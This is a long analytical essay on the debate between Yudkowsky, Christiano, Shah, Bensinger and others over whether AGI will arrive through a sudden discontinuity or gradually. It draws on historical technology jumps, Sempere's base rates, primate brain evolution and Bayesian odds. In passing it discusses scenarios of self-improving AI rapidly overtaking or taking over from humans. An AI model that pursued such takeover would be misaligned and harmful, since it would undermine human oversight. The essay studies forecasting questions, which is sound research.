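Bensinger suggested two possible links between past technologies and AI. The first was human bias. If technologies keep turning out to be smoother than people expect, people may be too ready to believe in jumps and should distrust their own arguments for one. He doubted that this bias alone could make the abrupt view as absurd as Christiano considered it. The second was how easy the world is to understand and exploit. In a world with simple, powerful principles, people would often make major breakthroughs,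 and humans and AGI would both have larger effects. The real world looks harder to exploit, so even a brilliant algorithm might achieve less than one would fear. Ngo accepted this second link, though less confidently than he thought Christiano did, and suggested a third, how competitive innovation is.

Cotra thought AI Impacts was asking a narrower question, which was how often someone finds an innovation that greatly improves a technology when people put a lot of resources into improving it. On her reading, bridges and AI are comparable as long as people are trying hard to improve both. She added that nobody was using the survey to forecast how much mature AI would change the world, since Christiano already agreed that the change would be enormous. Bensinger replied that he was asking about the first AGI and its immediate successors, and he didn't see how the modest effects of other inventions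 could show that the effects of these systems would be modest too.

The survey is an imperfect answer to Cotra's question because AI Impacts did not measure effort, and some of its trends, such as the altitude record that the Paris Gun broke, involved little competition. The cost studies by Farmer and his colleagues fit her question better, since companies nearly always want to make their products more cheaply. Cotra also guessed Yudkowsky would reply that AI researchers might not all be pushing toward AGI, and that AGI would have arrived much sooner if they had been. He said he could write an answer like that on somebody else's terms, but would never think that way himself.

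Shulman argued that gains in most fields, including computer science, are spread widely enough to average out. He expected progress to accelerate wildly once AI began to improve its own hardware and software. But he thought a sudden algorithmic leap, without weaker predecessors, would be a "separate, additional miracle" just as this feedback was starting.

The strength of this argument depends on whether the leap and the feedback are separate. If they are unrelated, it would be a remarkable coincidence for them to arrive together. On Yudkowsky's view, the leap starts the feedback, so their timing is no coincidence, although Shulman can still say that such leaps are rare. Shulman also conceded that a milestone is more likely to fall within a jump than the rarity of jumps would suggest, because each jump contains so much progress. He gave the example of AlexNet, which came just as neural networks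 were moving to much faster chips, but he still expected most milestones to fall outside jumps.

### Lessons about people

On 28 September Ngo listed three things that old technologies might teach us about AI: similarities between fields, how much effort and insight people usually need, and how people's predictions tend to go wrong. He thought Bensinger had argued well against similarities between fields, but that there might still be some deep resemblance nobody yet understands, just as the laws of statistics apply to very different subjects.

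The other two kinds of lesson are about people, who built steamships and are now building AI. If great leaps of insight are rare, and AGI can be reached with or without one, the route without one is more likely to come first. If people usually exaggerate how much a new technology differs from the old one, they may be doing the same with AGI.

Bensinger thought both lessons were too weak to matter. Suppose there are two ways to build a new kind of bomb, one that takes a stroke of genius and one that takes patient work. Knowing that genius is rare helps predict which will succeed first, but not how big the explosion will be. As for bias, he expected the two sides to keep naming biases that point in opposite directions. He thought even a rough calculation about the technology itself would be worth more.

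His objection is stronger against some uses of history than others. Ngo's point about insight is directly relevant to whether a small group could surprise everyone, which was a large part of the dispute, but much less relevant to what would happen afterward.

As his most general defence, Shah suggested that some unidentified cause keeps new discoveries from having an immediate impact in most fields. He thought the pattern was a fair starting point for forecasting AI even without an explanation. Bensinger accepted the form of the argument but doubted that an unknown cause could justify near-certainty.

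Bensinger said he would understand someone who gave Yudkowsky's scenario a 25 percent chance and thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. He would also understand someone who dismissed the scenario because they had a detailed picture of how intelligence works and could already see the path to AGI. But he was puzzled by someone who gave it perhaps 5 percent merely because machine learning is a crowded and competitive field. Even in a perfectly efficient market, people can be surprised by facts about physics that nobody had discovered.

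### An alien's bomb in 1800

Bensinger asked the others to imagine that in 1800 an alien announces that totally new physics will let people build bombs able to destroy a city. He then asked how likely it is that such a bomb would also ignite the atmosphere or otherwise destroy the Earth. No human invention had ever come close to doing so. Anyone who thinks sudden superhuman AI is very unlikely because nothing so extreme has happened before should, by the same reasoning, think a bomb that destroys the Earth is very unlikely too.

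Bensinger thought it would have been a mistake for anyone in 1800 to be confident about how much damage a new kind of bomb could do, because that depends on physics nobody knew then. He thought the history of boats and buildings was almost useless for predicting this. When physicists in the Manhattan Project worried about igniting the atmosphere, they settled the question by calculating how quickly burning air would lose energy, not by studying earlier explosives.

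Bensinger used the same alien to ask whether a lone mad scientist might build the bomb. He thought nearly all of the absurdity of a city-destroying weapon in a basement came from the weapon, and very little from the basement. As an invented example, suppose someone in 1800 gives a one in 1,000 chance that such weapons are possible, and a one in five chance that a loner would build the first one if they are. The whole story then has a one in 5,000 chance. Once the alien confirms that such weapons are possible, the chance rises to one in five. Bensinger thought basement AGI was similar, because most of its strangeness comes from general intelligence being so powerful, which gradualists accept.

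One reader thought a careful person in 1800 could have done better than Bensinger allowed. That person could have reasoned that meteors and volcanoes had not set off a reaction that consumed the planet, so a slightly different arrangement of matter probably would not either. Another reader answered that a universe in which nuclear bombs do ignite the air would have looked exactly the same in 1800, and that people who have survived one unprecedented event are likely to be too confident about the next.

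### Alice's skeleton

Shah thought the person in 1800 should start with a low probability and then revise it. He illustrated this with the claim that Alice has a fake skeleton hidden in her home. He specified that a machine had generated the claim at random, because otherwise the fact that somebody had mentioned a skeleton would be a clue.

How far a piece of evidence should shift the estimate depends on how much more common it is among people with skeletons than among people without them. If one home in ten has a skeleton, the odds that Alice has one are 1 to 9. If people with skeletons are three times as likely as others to love Halloween, learning that she loves it raises the odds to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. If Halloween lovers with skeletons are twenty times as likely as those without to run a haunted house, learning that she runs one raises the odds to 60 to 9, or 87 percent.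 These multipliers are invented, but they show why the starting estimate matters less as evidence comes in.

Shah anticipated the objection that anyone curious about Alice should study Alice rather than her neighbours. He agreed that this would be better, but argued that until somebody does it, betting against the skeleton is still right.

### Whether AI is like new physics

Both thought experiments raise the question of whether anything about AI resembles the "totally new physics" of the bomb. Shah doubted it, because he saw no difference in kind between a human brain and the neural networks that recognise images. He didn't see why reaching human-level intelligence should be any more of a turning point than building the first bridge longer than ten metres.

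Bensinger said he was not relying on mysterious new principles. Something allowed humans to do biochemistry and particle physics, although neither subject existed in the environment where their brains evolved. He used "AGI" to mean AI that can generalise in the same way, so he was comparing it to something that already exists. He thought the right comparison in 1800 would be a bomb that used processes like those in the Sun. Shah objected that this wording gives away part of the answer, because mentioning the Sun hints that it does not burn like an ordinary fire. He thought the phrase "processes like those in the human brain" gives a similar hint about AI.

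Estimates of the ages of the Sun and the Earth once provided good evidence for new physics. In the 1860s the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, calculated that a Sun powered by its own gravitational contraction had probably been shining for less than 100 million years. Many geologists thought that the Earth was much older. If both were right, the Sun had an undiscovered source of energy, and that source was unlikely to be only about as powerful as gunpowder. One reader who discussed the transcript made this argument and pointed out that nobody has a similar calculation showing that a human brain can't be a larger or better-trained version of something already familiar.

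Developments since 2021 favour Shah on this point, since the leading language models are still transformers. Shah had asked whether Bensinger would change his mind if he learned that AGI is only ordinary AI on a larger scale, and expected that he would not. That seems a fair guess, because Bensinger's comparison with humans depends only on there being a point at which abilities start to spread widely, and a familiar method could reach such a point.

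Another reader suggested sorting past technologies by whether the theory came before the machine. Thomas Savery patented his steam engine in 1698, but Sadi Carnot did not publish a theory of the efficiency of such engines until 1824, so engineers spent more than a century improving bad engines by trial and error. The builders of the atomic bomb had the theory first, and the designers of the Hiroshima bomb knew roughly what to expect from it. The reader exaggerated in saying that the first bombs were close to the physical limit, since the Hiroshima bomb split less than 2 percent of its uranium.

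AI is more like the steam engine in this respect, because researchers have no theory that predicts which abilities a larger model will have. That should make a nearly perfect first version less likely.

### Natural selection, humans and AGI

Yudkowsky's own comparison was between natural selection, humans and AGI. He called them "an obvious set", although he said they differed too much, and were too few, for a proper forecast from a reference class. His main evidence was the contrast between humans and chimpanzees. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95 percent of the human brain's machinery but less than 10 percent of humanity's effect on the world. Human brains evolved while people were chipping hand axes, carrying water and outwitting one another, yet those brains could later build nuclear power plants. He inferred that a modest change to a design can make it useful in a vast number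 of new areas.

Christiano had answered the argument from the jump between chimpanzees and humans in his 2018 essay. Natural selection favours whatever helps animals reproduce, and a chimpanzee slightly better at engineering would have gained nothing from it. The quantity under selection can therefore improve steadily while another quantity that happens to depend on it changes very suddenly. Scott Alexander compared this to a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department. When it hires salespeople, its sales rise from almost nothing to millions, but only because it had neglected something obvious. AI companies care about usefulness from the beginning, so Christiano expected them to find useful but limited systems early.

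Yudkowsky replied that why natural selection arrived at humans mattered less than the fact that it did, because humans show that for some possible minds a small change brings a huge gain in ability. He agreed that AI might take a different path. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, picks up shallow patterns much faster than selection changes genes, so AI could master many tasks before it became deeply general. He objected to treating that possibility as the default.

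Yudkowsky and Christiano were each partly right. Human evolution shows that there is a point where small changes produce a large gain in ability. It is much weaker evidence about how many intermediate systems people would build and sell before reaching that point, because evolution had no developers trying to sell products.

### Bigger brains or better ones

The significance of the human case also depends on how human brains differ from ape brains. Steady scaling was enough if human brains are mostly larger versions of ape brains, but one new idea may have mattered a great deal if they work differently. Cotra asked Yudkowsky whether his view of AI would be affected if the difference were mainly size, and he said it would.

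He concluded that hominids had inherited better "algorithms", meaning better ways of wiring a brain, which made extra brain tissue worth having. He did not think size was the main reason humans became intelligent. An elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's, and large dinosaurs could have supported bigger brains more easily than small apes could. If extra tissue were enough, some large animal should have become intelligent long before humans did.

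Christiano thought that the number of neurons, especially in the cerebral cortex, probably explained most of the gap between chimpanzees and humans. Elephants have larger brains than humans, but they are weaker evidence against him than they appear, because their cortex has only about 6 billion neurons, roughly as many as a chimpanzee's and far fewer than a human's 16 billion. He also noted that chimpanzees are exceptionally clever animals, and that brain size had been growing at an increasing rate in both primates and birds. It would be a great coincidence if the decisive change came only after such a long period of earlier progress.

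He supported this with a rough calculation. Extrapolating the relationship between brain size and test scores in humans down to a chimpanzee-sized brain gives a score about four standard deviations below the human average, or an IQ of 40. Yudkowsky answered that most people with an IQ of 40 have suffered some kind of damage, so they are a poor guide to what a healthy but smaller human brain could do.

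Yudkowsky and Cotra were closer on earlier evolutionary history. Yudkowsky agreed that most of the important improvements must already have been present in the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. Cotra pointed out that he had argued for a major innovation between dinosaurs and humans, but not yet for one between chimpanzees and humans. Only an innovation after the split from chimpanzees would support a last-minute leap to AGI.

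### Culture and the pace of evolution

On 28 September Tallinn summed up the two positions. Those who expect catastrophe think that something clicked in the hominid brain and took hominids "from banana classifiers to spaceship builders". Gradualists think that brains became just good enough for each generation to build on the knowledge of the last, and that this accumulated culture made spaceships possible. He suggested asking how long AI will depend on human culture. An AI that soon works directly from physics could quickly leave people behind, but people would have time to respond if it kept working through human society for ten years or more.

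One reader argued that culture could produce a threshold. The reader imagined giving many copies of a 12-year-old's mind 1,000 years to read the whole internet and then do something useful. They would probably achieve little, whereas copies of the same person at 19 might achieve a great deal. Somewhere between the two ages, the copies become able to notice bad plans, divide up the work and improve their own thinking, and the reader thought this might happen quite abruptly. If so, the first AI that can learn well from today's large stock of recorded knowledge would have an advantage.

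Christiano argued that the human takeover was not a leap. He guessed that humans needed a few hundred thousand years to build a civilisation, and that natural selection needed about as long to improve their minds noticeably. He thought this was why humans were the ones to build one. If they had been much slower, a cleverer descendant would have overtaken them, and if they had been much faster, a less intelligent ancestor would already have done it. By the same reasoning, self-improving AI should take over from human researchers when it is about as fast as they are, not thousands of times faster. Christiano admitted that the argument was less certain for evolution, since selection was not optimising for a species that could improve itself.

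Yudkowsky replied that people who reason from smooth trends would have been wrong at every stage of this history. Five million years ago they would have dismissed the idea that brains could outpace evolution. Even 20,000 years ago they would have found hand axes unimpressive next to a liver or a wasp's sting. Christiano thought a sensible observer 20,000 years ago would instead have seen culture speeding up and expected enormous changes within tens of thousands of years. Neither claim can be tested, and Christiano's benefits from hindsight.

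### Steve Jobs's successor

Christiano and Yudkowsky each suspected the other of choosing comparisons by feel. On 28 September, Yudkowsky gave the example of Apple co-founder Steve Jobs, who he said had looked for a successor with 90 percent of his taste in design, could have offered almost unlimited money, and found nobody. Another successful founder had told Yudkowsky that he would gladly pay $100 million for somebody who could do 80 percent of what he did. Yudkowsky himself had spent years writing essays because he believed that many young people could become thinkers much like him if they had better guidance than he'd had, and he thought the attempt had largely failed.

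Yudkowsky took these cases as evidence about AI projects. He argued that a gradualist should expect any outstanding person to have close rivals, since there are billions of humans and all are built to nearly the same design. If such people have no close rivals, he saw no reason why a leading AI project should have any, since there are far fewer AI projects and they differ more from one another. He suspected that gradualists would explain the failure away afterwards. He compared their method to the theory that a coin always lands heads on "Heady" occasions, where one step in identifying a Heady occasion is to check how the coin landed.

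The Jobs story is poorly supported. Ngo asked for evidence that Jobs had searched hard for a successor other than Tim Cook, who took over in 2011, and Yudkowsky said he was relying on what an acquaintance had told him. By the time of this exchange, Apple's market value had risen roughly sevenfold under Cook. The company therefore did well without Jobs, although its growth does not show that Cook has his eye for design.

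Shulman thought gradualism was consistent with the existence of people like Jobs. Many human abilities follow something like a bell curve, and people who are extreme in several ways at once are very rare. If three abilities were unrelated and Jobs was in the top thousandth for each, only one person in a billion would match him, or about eight people alive. Abilities are partly related, which makes such people somewhat more common, but also requiring the right experience and temperament makes them rarer again. Markets then magnify small differences, because the best manager gets to run the largest company. Shulman expected the leading technology firms to stay only months or a few years ahead, based on the same kind of data.

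Christiano answered more simply that he expected progress in a field to be like past progress in that field, and elections to be like past elections, so he saw no contradiction in thinking that technologies improve smoothly while people differ greatly. He thought Yudkowsky must be doing much the same, or he would be astonished by every uneventful year in batteries, microscopes and solar panels. This is a fair account of how people forecast, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because somebody still has to decide whether AGI belongs with "past progress in AI", and they disagreed about that.

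### Startups that promise revolutions

Karnofsky replied that if he gave more than a 5 percent chance to the kind of leap Yudkowsky and Bensinger described, he didn't know how to avoid giving more than 5 percent to countless startups that promise to transform their industries. The startups' plans also sound plausible in detail and depend on unknown facts about the physical world. He mentioned Peter Thiel, who had made a great deal of money as an investor and had backed a number of companies with grand plans for physical products. Karnofsky thought that none had come close to achieving those plans, though some had profited from something less exciting.

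Someone who gives each of 100 such startups a 5 percent chance of success should expect about five successes. If the startups' outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95^100, or about 0.6 percent. A long run of failures would therefore be strong evidence that this way of judging plans is too generous, even if each judgement seemed reasonable when it was made.

But Karnofsky's account of the record was a quick impression, and one of Thiel's investments counts against it. Thiel's firm invested in SpaceX in 2008, and SpaceX has since transformed the rocket launch business, though it has not reached its founder's goal of settling Mars. Karnofsky also said he had good reasons to think that AI in particular might take over the world, but no good reason to expect it to arrive by a sudden leap, other than the bare claim that general intelligence is different.

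Soares observed that neither side could use the other's model without getting silly results. Yudkowsky and Bensinger made bad predictions about Steve Jobs when they tried to reason as gradualists, and Christiano and Karnofsky made bad predictions about startups when they tried to believe in powerful undiscovered secrets. Each side may have been testing a caricature of the other's view. Christiano did not think his view applied to Jobs, and Bensinger had argued only that general intelligence deserved special treatment because it had already taken over the world once.

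### Small steps and rare jumps

A reader who goes by davidad offered a mathematical description of the quarrel. Suppose that progress toward AGI is a quantity that changes over time, and that AGI arrives when it first crosses some line. Under fairly general assumptions, its movement is the sum of three parts:

change = steady drift + many small random steps + occasional large jumps

Mathematicians call the second part diffusion, after the way ink spreads through water as its particles are jostled. According to davidad, gradualists assume that the jumps are small enough for a forecaster to ignore. Their opponents assume that the diffusion can be ignored, and expect a jump to carry the quantity past the threshold.

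This would explain why they disagreed about the value of history. Small steps happen often, so even a short record contains many of them. With 50 yearly measurements, a forecaster can estimate their typical size to within about 10 percent. Diffusions in different fields also resemble one another, since a forecaster needs to know little more than their average direction and how much they vary. Farmer and Lafond's forecasts of technology costs are consistent with this.

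Rare jumps leave much less evidence. If a field has a 1 percent chance of a jump each year, there is about a 60 percent chance that a 50-year record will contain none. That record would look the same as one from a field where jumps never happen. Even with a 6 percent yearly chance, the record would contain no jumps about one time in twenty. If the record does contain a jump, one example is weak evidence of how large the next will be. The causes also differ from case to case, so nobody could have learned about the energy in a uranium atom by studying the jump in ship size that came with the *Great Eastern*.

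The model also explains the mistakes that each side accused the other of making. People who think in small steps assume that abilities vary smoothly from person to person, with no large gaps, so they are too optimistic about replacing Steve Jobs. People who think in jumps expect inventors to overcome a large barrier all at once, when they usually have to do it gradually, so they put too much faith in startups.

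Davidad suspected that Yudkowsky believed in both diffusion and jumps. That would let Yudkowsky predict another unsurprising year for solar panels, accept that trends sometimes break upward, and still give little weight to trends when thinking about AGI. The position is consistent but hard to test, because most years would look the same whether or not it was true.

A forecaster can collect more jumps by combining the records of many technologies, as AI Impacts did with thirty-eight trends. But the combined record helps to forecast AI only if the chance of a jump in ships or superconductors is related to the chance of a jump in AI. Bensinger's two universes were meant to cast doubt on that relationship.

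## From rare jumps to a probability

If Bensinger's doubts are mistaken and other technologies are evidence about AI, the historical record should give a probability for a jump. Several participants in the dialogues used 5 percent, but nobody had counted cases to get it. Shah had only imagined that one technology in twenty, nuclear weapons, made an abrupt jump that mattered, and he would have started from the same figure for AI. Sempere read the discussion and replied that he had counted, and that big jumps were much more common than 5 percent.

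### Fifty technologies from Wikipedia

In *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), Sempere tried to avoid the selection bias in AI Impacts' survey by taking 50 technologies from Wikipedia's collection of histories of technology. Its editors were probably not thinking about jumps when they compiled it, although they may have favoured famous technologies and the English-speaking world. The sample ranges from aviation and spaceflight to candles, condoms, roller coasters and perpetual motion machines.

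For most of the 50 technologies, Sempere read the Wikipedia article and judged whether the history contained a plausible jump and how big it was. He did not require data, because he wanted to include jumps that nobody had measured. The judgements are one person's opinions after quick reading. He suspected that his interest in jumps made him see too many, and suggested pooling the judgements of many people.

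| Plausible jump? | Big | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | 5 | 3 | 19 |
| Maybe | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| Probably not | – | – | – | 18 |

Twelve of the 50 technologies, or 24 percent, had a big jump. Even if all 50 were classified correctly, the sample is so small that the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent.

Sempere's lower estimate is 8 percent. He assumed that on closer study only a third of his 12 big jumps, or four, would count as large and robust by AI Impacts' standard. He took that fraction from AI Impacts' results and did not check the cases. He also thought the standard too strict, since it discards real jumps with poor data, and he was surprised that it excluded the fall in book prices after Gutenberg.

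A commenter from AI Impacts compared the two lists and found that the survey had covered eight of Sempere's technologies, seven of which he had marked as big jumps. The survey had found jumps in three of those seven (43 percent), all large and robust, so a third may be too low. But a field like aviation contains many separate trends, and a jump somewhere in the field is much more likely than a jump in any one trend. Sempere answered that eight cases were too few to distinguish a third from 43 percent. He then divided his list into 21 broad fields and 29 narrow ones, and big jumps were equally common in both, at 24 percent.

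He also estimated how often jumps happen per year. The average time from a technology's first mention to its first big jump was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Technologies with very long histories, such as printing and aluminium, dominate that average. The earliest jump on his list was Gutenberg's press in 1450, and the next came in 1850. He therefore dropped printing and counted from 1750, or later if the technology began later. The remaining 11 waits ranged from 13 to 163 years and averaged 88, which is roughly 1 percent a year for a technology that ever has a jump. He thought that about one technology in ten has a large, robust jump, so the rate for technologies in general is again about 0.1 percent a year.

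This matches AI Impacts' rate, but Sempere's 1 percent figure is shaky. It leaves out every technology that has not jumped, and no wait that starts in 1750 or later could exceed about 270 years. Among trends with at least one large, robust jump, Grace found a rate of 0.2 percent a year. A cruder method is to count years for all 50 technologies. If each has existed for about 200 years since 1750, the total is 10,000 years. Four jumps in that time would be a rate of 0.04 percent a year, and 12 would be 0.12 percent. So the rate of 0.1 percent a year still holds to within a factor of two or three.

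For AI, Sempere raised the figures to a 30 percent chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does have one, about a 2 percent chance each year. Multiplied, these give 0.6 percent a year, six times the general rate. He said he had no principled method and was drawing on his experience as a forecaster. He also warned that the numbers might apply only while humans do the research.

One of his reasons was that GPT-3 might have been a jump. Some commenters disagreed, because OpenAI had spent more money to follow a trend it had already measured. One commenter imagined an extreme case in which a government secretly spends a trillion dollars on a model, ten thousand times the $100 million cost of the largest known projects. Spending on the largest models was growing so fast that the secret project would be slightly less than four years ahead of the trend, too little for AI Impacts to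 count as a jump. It is therefore hard to apply the rates of hundred-year jumps in ships and bridges to a field that moves this fast.

### Shah's reply

Shah replied to Sempere in the comments on the conversation that Christiano and colleagues published. He called 24 percent "pretty reasonable" as the chance of a big jump at some point in a field's history, but gave four reasons for a much lower figure in the case that mattered.

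- **Timing.** The jump has to come at about the point where AI first matches humans. A 24 percent chance of a jump somewhere on the curve is compatible with 5 percent at that point.
- **Effort.** AI research is sixty years old and well funded, so people have probably found most of the easy gains.
- **Cause.** Nobody can point to anything that should produce a jump. Shah thought that people could have predicted the jumps in nuclear weapons and spaceflight from the physics, though he allowed that this might be hindsight.
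- **Size.** The jump in dispute is far larger than those on Sempere's list. It is as if the first bomb able to destroy a city had also destroyed the Earth.

Together these would put his estimate far below 5 percent, before he allowed for the chance that his whole way of thinking was wrong. He gave more weight to milder kinds of abruptness, such as world output doubling in one year before it has ever doubled in four years.

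Shah then went through the 12 big jumps, warning that he knew very little about most of the fields.

| Field | Jump that Sempere saw | Shah's view |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | The Wright brothers' flight | A first appearance, with little effect at the time |
| Nuclear technology | The fission bomb, then the hydrogen bomb | A jump from new physics, with huge effort and huge effects |
| Petroleum | Rapid growth from about 1850 | Use of any product soars when it replaces a worse one |
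| Printing | Gutenberg's press | Counts as a jump |
| Spaceflight | The space race | A first appearance from new physics, after huge effort |
| Rockets | Better nozzles, and Germany's V-2 | Sounds relevant to AI, but he wanted numbers |
| Aluminium | Two processes that made the metal cheap | Probably relevant to AI |
| Radar | Very fast wartime development | More effort bought more progress, as gradualists expect |
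| Radio | Marconi's system, then transistor sets | Fast progress from frequent innovations, which fits gradualism |
| Automobile | Ford's production methods | Unsurprising, since few people had yet tried to build cars faster |
| Transistor | The MOSFET | Not a jump |
| PCR, a way of copying DNA | The method itself | A first appearance, or close to one |

Shah estimated, for example, that around Gutenberg's time Europeans were producing about 50,000 manuscripts a year with about 25,000 person-years of labour, but that far fewer people were working on better ways to produce them, so a jump in printing would not surprise a gradualist. Sempere had suggested that the jump came from Europeans applying an existing Chinese technique to a much simpler alphabet. He marked this explanation as probably wrong after another reader pointed out that Gutenberg's method of casting type had no Chinese precedent.

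Sempere had cited a rocket nozzle that raised efficiency from 2 percent to 64 percent. Shah accepted that this sounded like a real jump and wanted to know how much people had cared about it. Shah was less sure about radio than the table suggests, because AI Impacts had made progress in telecommunications look smooth by fitting an unusual curve. He said he would never have chosen that curve before seeing the data.

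Shah's review leaves printing, rockets and aluminium, or three of the 50 (6 percent). Adding the atomic bomb makes four (8 percent). He and Sempere therefore reached nearly the same count in different ways, and they differed mainly in their adjustments for AI.

Sempere's data gives little support to the argument from effort. Broad fields probably attract more people and money than narrow ones, yet big jumps were just as common in them. Radar also shows that a sudden increase in effort can produce a jump. Shah was right that gradualists expect this, but that made the jump no less harmful to German submarines, whose effectiveness fell greatly once the Allies deployed radar.

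The argument from cause depends on how often people see a jump coming. If they could have foreseen a fraction *f* of past jumps, and they see no sign of one now, the odds of a jump should fall to about (1 − *f*) times their earlier value. Even if half of jumps are foreseeable, the odds only halve. The fraction may be lower, since most physicists did not foresee the 1987 superconductor, and did not foresee the atomic bomb until a few years before it was built.

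AI Impacts had earlier reviewed the proposed causes of a jump in AI and found none convincing. One was that intelligence might depend on a single simple algorithm. Another was that an AI has to be adequate at every part of a job before it can replace a person, by which time it will be far better than people at some parts. A self-driving car that is safe enough for the road, for example, may be much better than any human at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts mostly replied that people have invented many simple things and new processes often replace old ones, so if these features caused jumps, jumps would be common. But it wrote this when it had verified only about five jumps and called the base rate "extremely low". Its later survey found more jumps than Grace had expected, so replies that rest on the rarity of jumps are now somewhat weaker.

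### A rare event that covers much of the ground

The timing argument looks strongest when one counts years. At 0.1 percent a year, the chance that a given trend has a large, robust jump in a given decade is

1 − 0.999¹⁰ ≈ 1 percent

If the year in which AI matches humans is independent of when jumps occur, the chance of a jump in that year is 0.1 percent.

But the year does depend on jumps, because a jump carries a trend past many levels at once. If a trend rises one point a year for 86 years and 14 points in one other year, only about 1 percent of the years contain a jump, but that jump accounts for 14 of the 100 points gained. Someone who picked a level beforehand, without knowing where the jump would come, would have a 14 percent chance of picking one that the trend crossed during the jump. Similarly, passengers who arrive at a bus stop at random tend to land in the longer gaps between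 buses, because long gaps take up more of the day.

In AI Impacts' trends the average share of progress that came from large, robust jumps was also 14 percent, or 16 percent if one counts progress in logarithms. The right figure depends on the question:

| Question | Chance of a large, robust jump |
|---|---|
| Will this trend jump next year? | 0.1 percent |
| Will the next record be a jump? | 1.4 percent |
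| Will the trend cross a given level in a jump? | 14 percent |

Yudkowsky claimed that an AI system might first match human scientists with little warning, though he did not claim to know when. The natural starting point for the chance of reaching that level in a jump is 14 percent, provided that where the level lies is unrelated to where the jumps fall. Yudkowsky would say the two are related, because general ability is the kind of thing that makes a system leap ahead, and this would push the figure up.

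This weakens the timing argument but does not eliminate it. The chance that a field crosses the important level in a jump is roughly the chance that it ever has a jump, multiplied by the share of its progress that comes from jumps if it has any. Grace put that share at 38 percent. With AI Impacts' frequency of 32 percent, the product is 12 percent, close to the measured 14 percent. With Sempere's 24 percent it is 9 percent, and with his stricter 8 percent it is 3 percent. Requiring the jump to occur at one particular level therefore divides the figure by between two and three, whereas counting years would divide it by hundreds.

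The 14 percent is an upper bound because of how AI Impacts selected its trends. The ordinary trends it left out would probably have added zeros, or values close to zero, to the average. If the chosen trends were three times as likely as others to contain a jump, the figure for a typical trend would be about 5 percent. The estimates of 3 and 9 percent are also partly affected by this selection, since the 38 percent comes from the same trends. They also combine a frequency for whole fields with a share for single trends, but a field that jumps in one respect may progress smoothly in others.

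Accounting for the size of the jumps would lower all these figures further. Of the ten events in the survey, only the atomic bomb came close to giving its owner a decisive advantage. If one jump in ten has consequences that large, 14 percent becomes 1.4 percent and 3 percent becomes 0.3 percent. Shah gave a reason not to lower them that much. He expected AI to matter much more than most technologies, so a jump of ordinary size in the underlying trend could have far larger effects.

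### Shulman's penalty

Shulman objected that the abrupt view requires a rare leap just as AI begins to improve itself. In the conversation about prototypes that Christiano and colleagues published, he said this "takes a big probability penalty".

He gave no number, but the record suggests a range. If the acceleration takes four years from its first clear signs to its end, and jumps come at 0.1 percent a year independently of it, the chance of a jump in that time is about 0.4 percent, a penalty of 250 to 1. However, he conceded that milestones fall disproportionately inside jumps, "but still mostly not", which fits the 14 percent well and reduces the penalty to about 6 to 1. He thought a jump due to an algorithmic change without precedent in computer science was even less likely, so his own penalty was presumably larger.

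A penalty of this kind sets how much other evidence the abrupt view needs. In the form of odds, Bayes' rule says

new odds = old odds × (how much better the evidence fits the abrupt view)

The next table gives the multiplier needed to get from each starting point to three probabilities: the 25 percent that Bensinger found understandable, 50 percent, and the roughly 90 percent that he attributed to Yudkowsky.

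| Starting chance | To reach 25 percent | To reach 50 percent | To reach 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 percent | 11 | 32 | 291 |
| 9 percent | 3 | 10 | 91 |
| 14 percent | 2 | 6 | 55 |

Someone who thinks the contrast between humans and chimpanzees is ten times as likely if AI will leap than if it won't could reasonably end up with a 25 to 60 percent probability of a leap. Reaching 90 percent would take much stronger evidence about intelligence itself.

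These figures give the chance of a jump, but a takeoff can also be fast without one. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy worked through this possibility in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He measured takeoff from the first AI that could readily do 20 percent of the world's cognitive work to the first that could do all of it. His best guess was that the second AI would need 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) as the first. He expected the effective compute in the largest training runs to grow at least fivefold a year during takeoff, and possibly a hundredfold. The gap would close in nearly six years at the slower rate and in two years at the faster one. He also considered a gap of only tenfold, based on the difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains. That gap would close in 17 months at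 the slower rate and in six months at the faster one, without a break in any trend.

Davidson put the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year at about 15 percent even if progress is entirely continuous, and at about 25 percent overall. These estimates imply at least a 12 percent chance that progress is not continuous, because jumps must account for the difference. That is close to Grace's 14 percent, though Davidson called his estimates "very much in flux". By his estimates, more than half of the risk of a very fast takeoff comes from continuous progress, which the record of jumps does not measure.

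### What one precedent is worth

Yudkowsky repeatedly cited the atomic bomb as an example of a technology jump, and Christiano repeatedly accepted the example without changing his mind. Both were being reasonable, because how much a single confirmed case should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before.

An observer might be 95 percent sure that technologies never make such jumps and give the other 5 percent to the view that one technology in twenty does. This observer would put the chance that a new technology makes such a jump at 5 percent of 5 percent, or 0.25 percent. The bomb rules out the first view, so the forecast rises to 5 percent, a twentyfold increase. An observer who had been 99 percent sure would also end at 5 percent, after a hundredfold increase.

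Now take an observer who already believes that one technology in twenty jumps, and who holds this about as firmly as if they had watched 20 technologies and seen one jump. New cases can be added to those imaginary ones:

new estimate = (1 + jumps observed) ÷ (20 + technologies observed)

If a technology drawn at random turned out to be the atomic bomb, the estimate would rise to 2 ÷ 21, or 9.5 percent. But people mention the bomb because it jumped, so a fair count includes the technologies they passed over to find it. If they passed over 19, the estimate is 2 ÷ 40, which is 5 percent again. An observer who starts at 5 percent would already expect an example like the bomb, because among 50 technologies that each have a 5 percent chance of a jump, the chance of at least one jump is 92 percent.

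Unlike a precedent, a count of jumps can change this second observer's estimate. Counting four jumps among Sempere's 50 technologies raises it to 5 ÷ 70, or 7 percent. Counting all 12 of his big jumps raises it to 13 ÷ 70, or 19 percent. The difference between a small rise and a nearly fourfold one therefore depends on eight cases, including petroleum, radar and the motor car, that Sempere judged from their Wikipedia articles.
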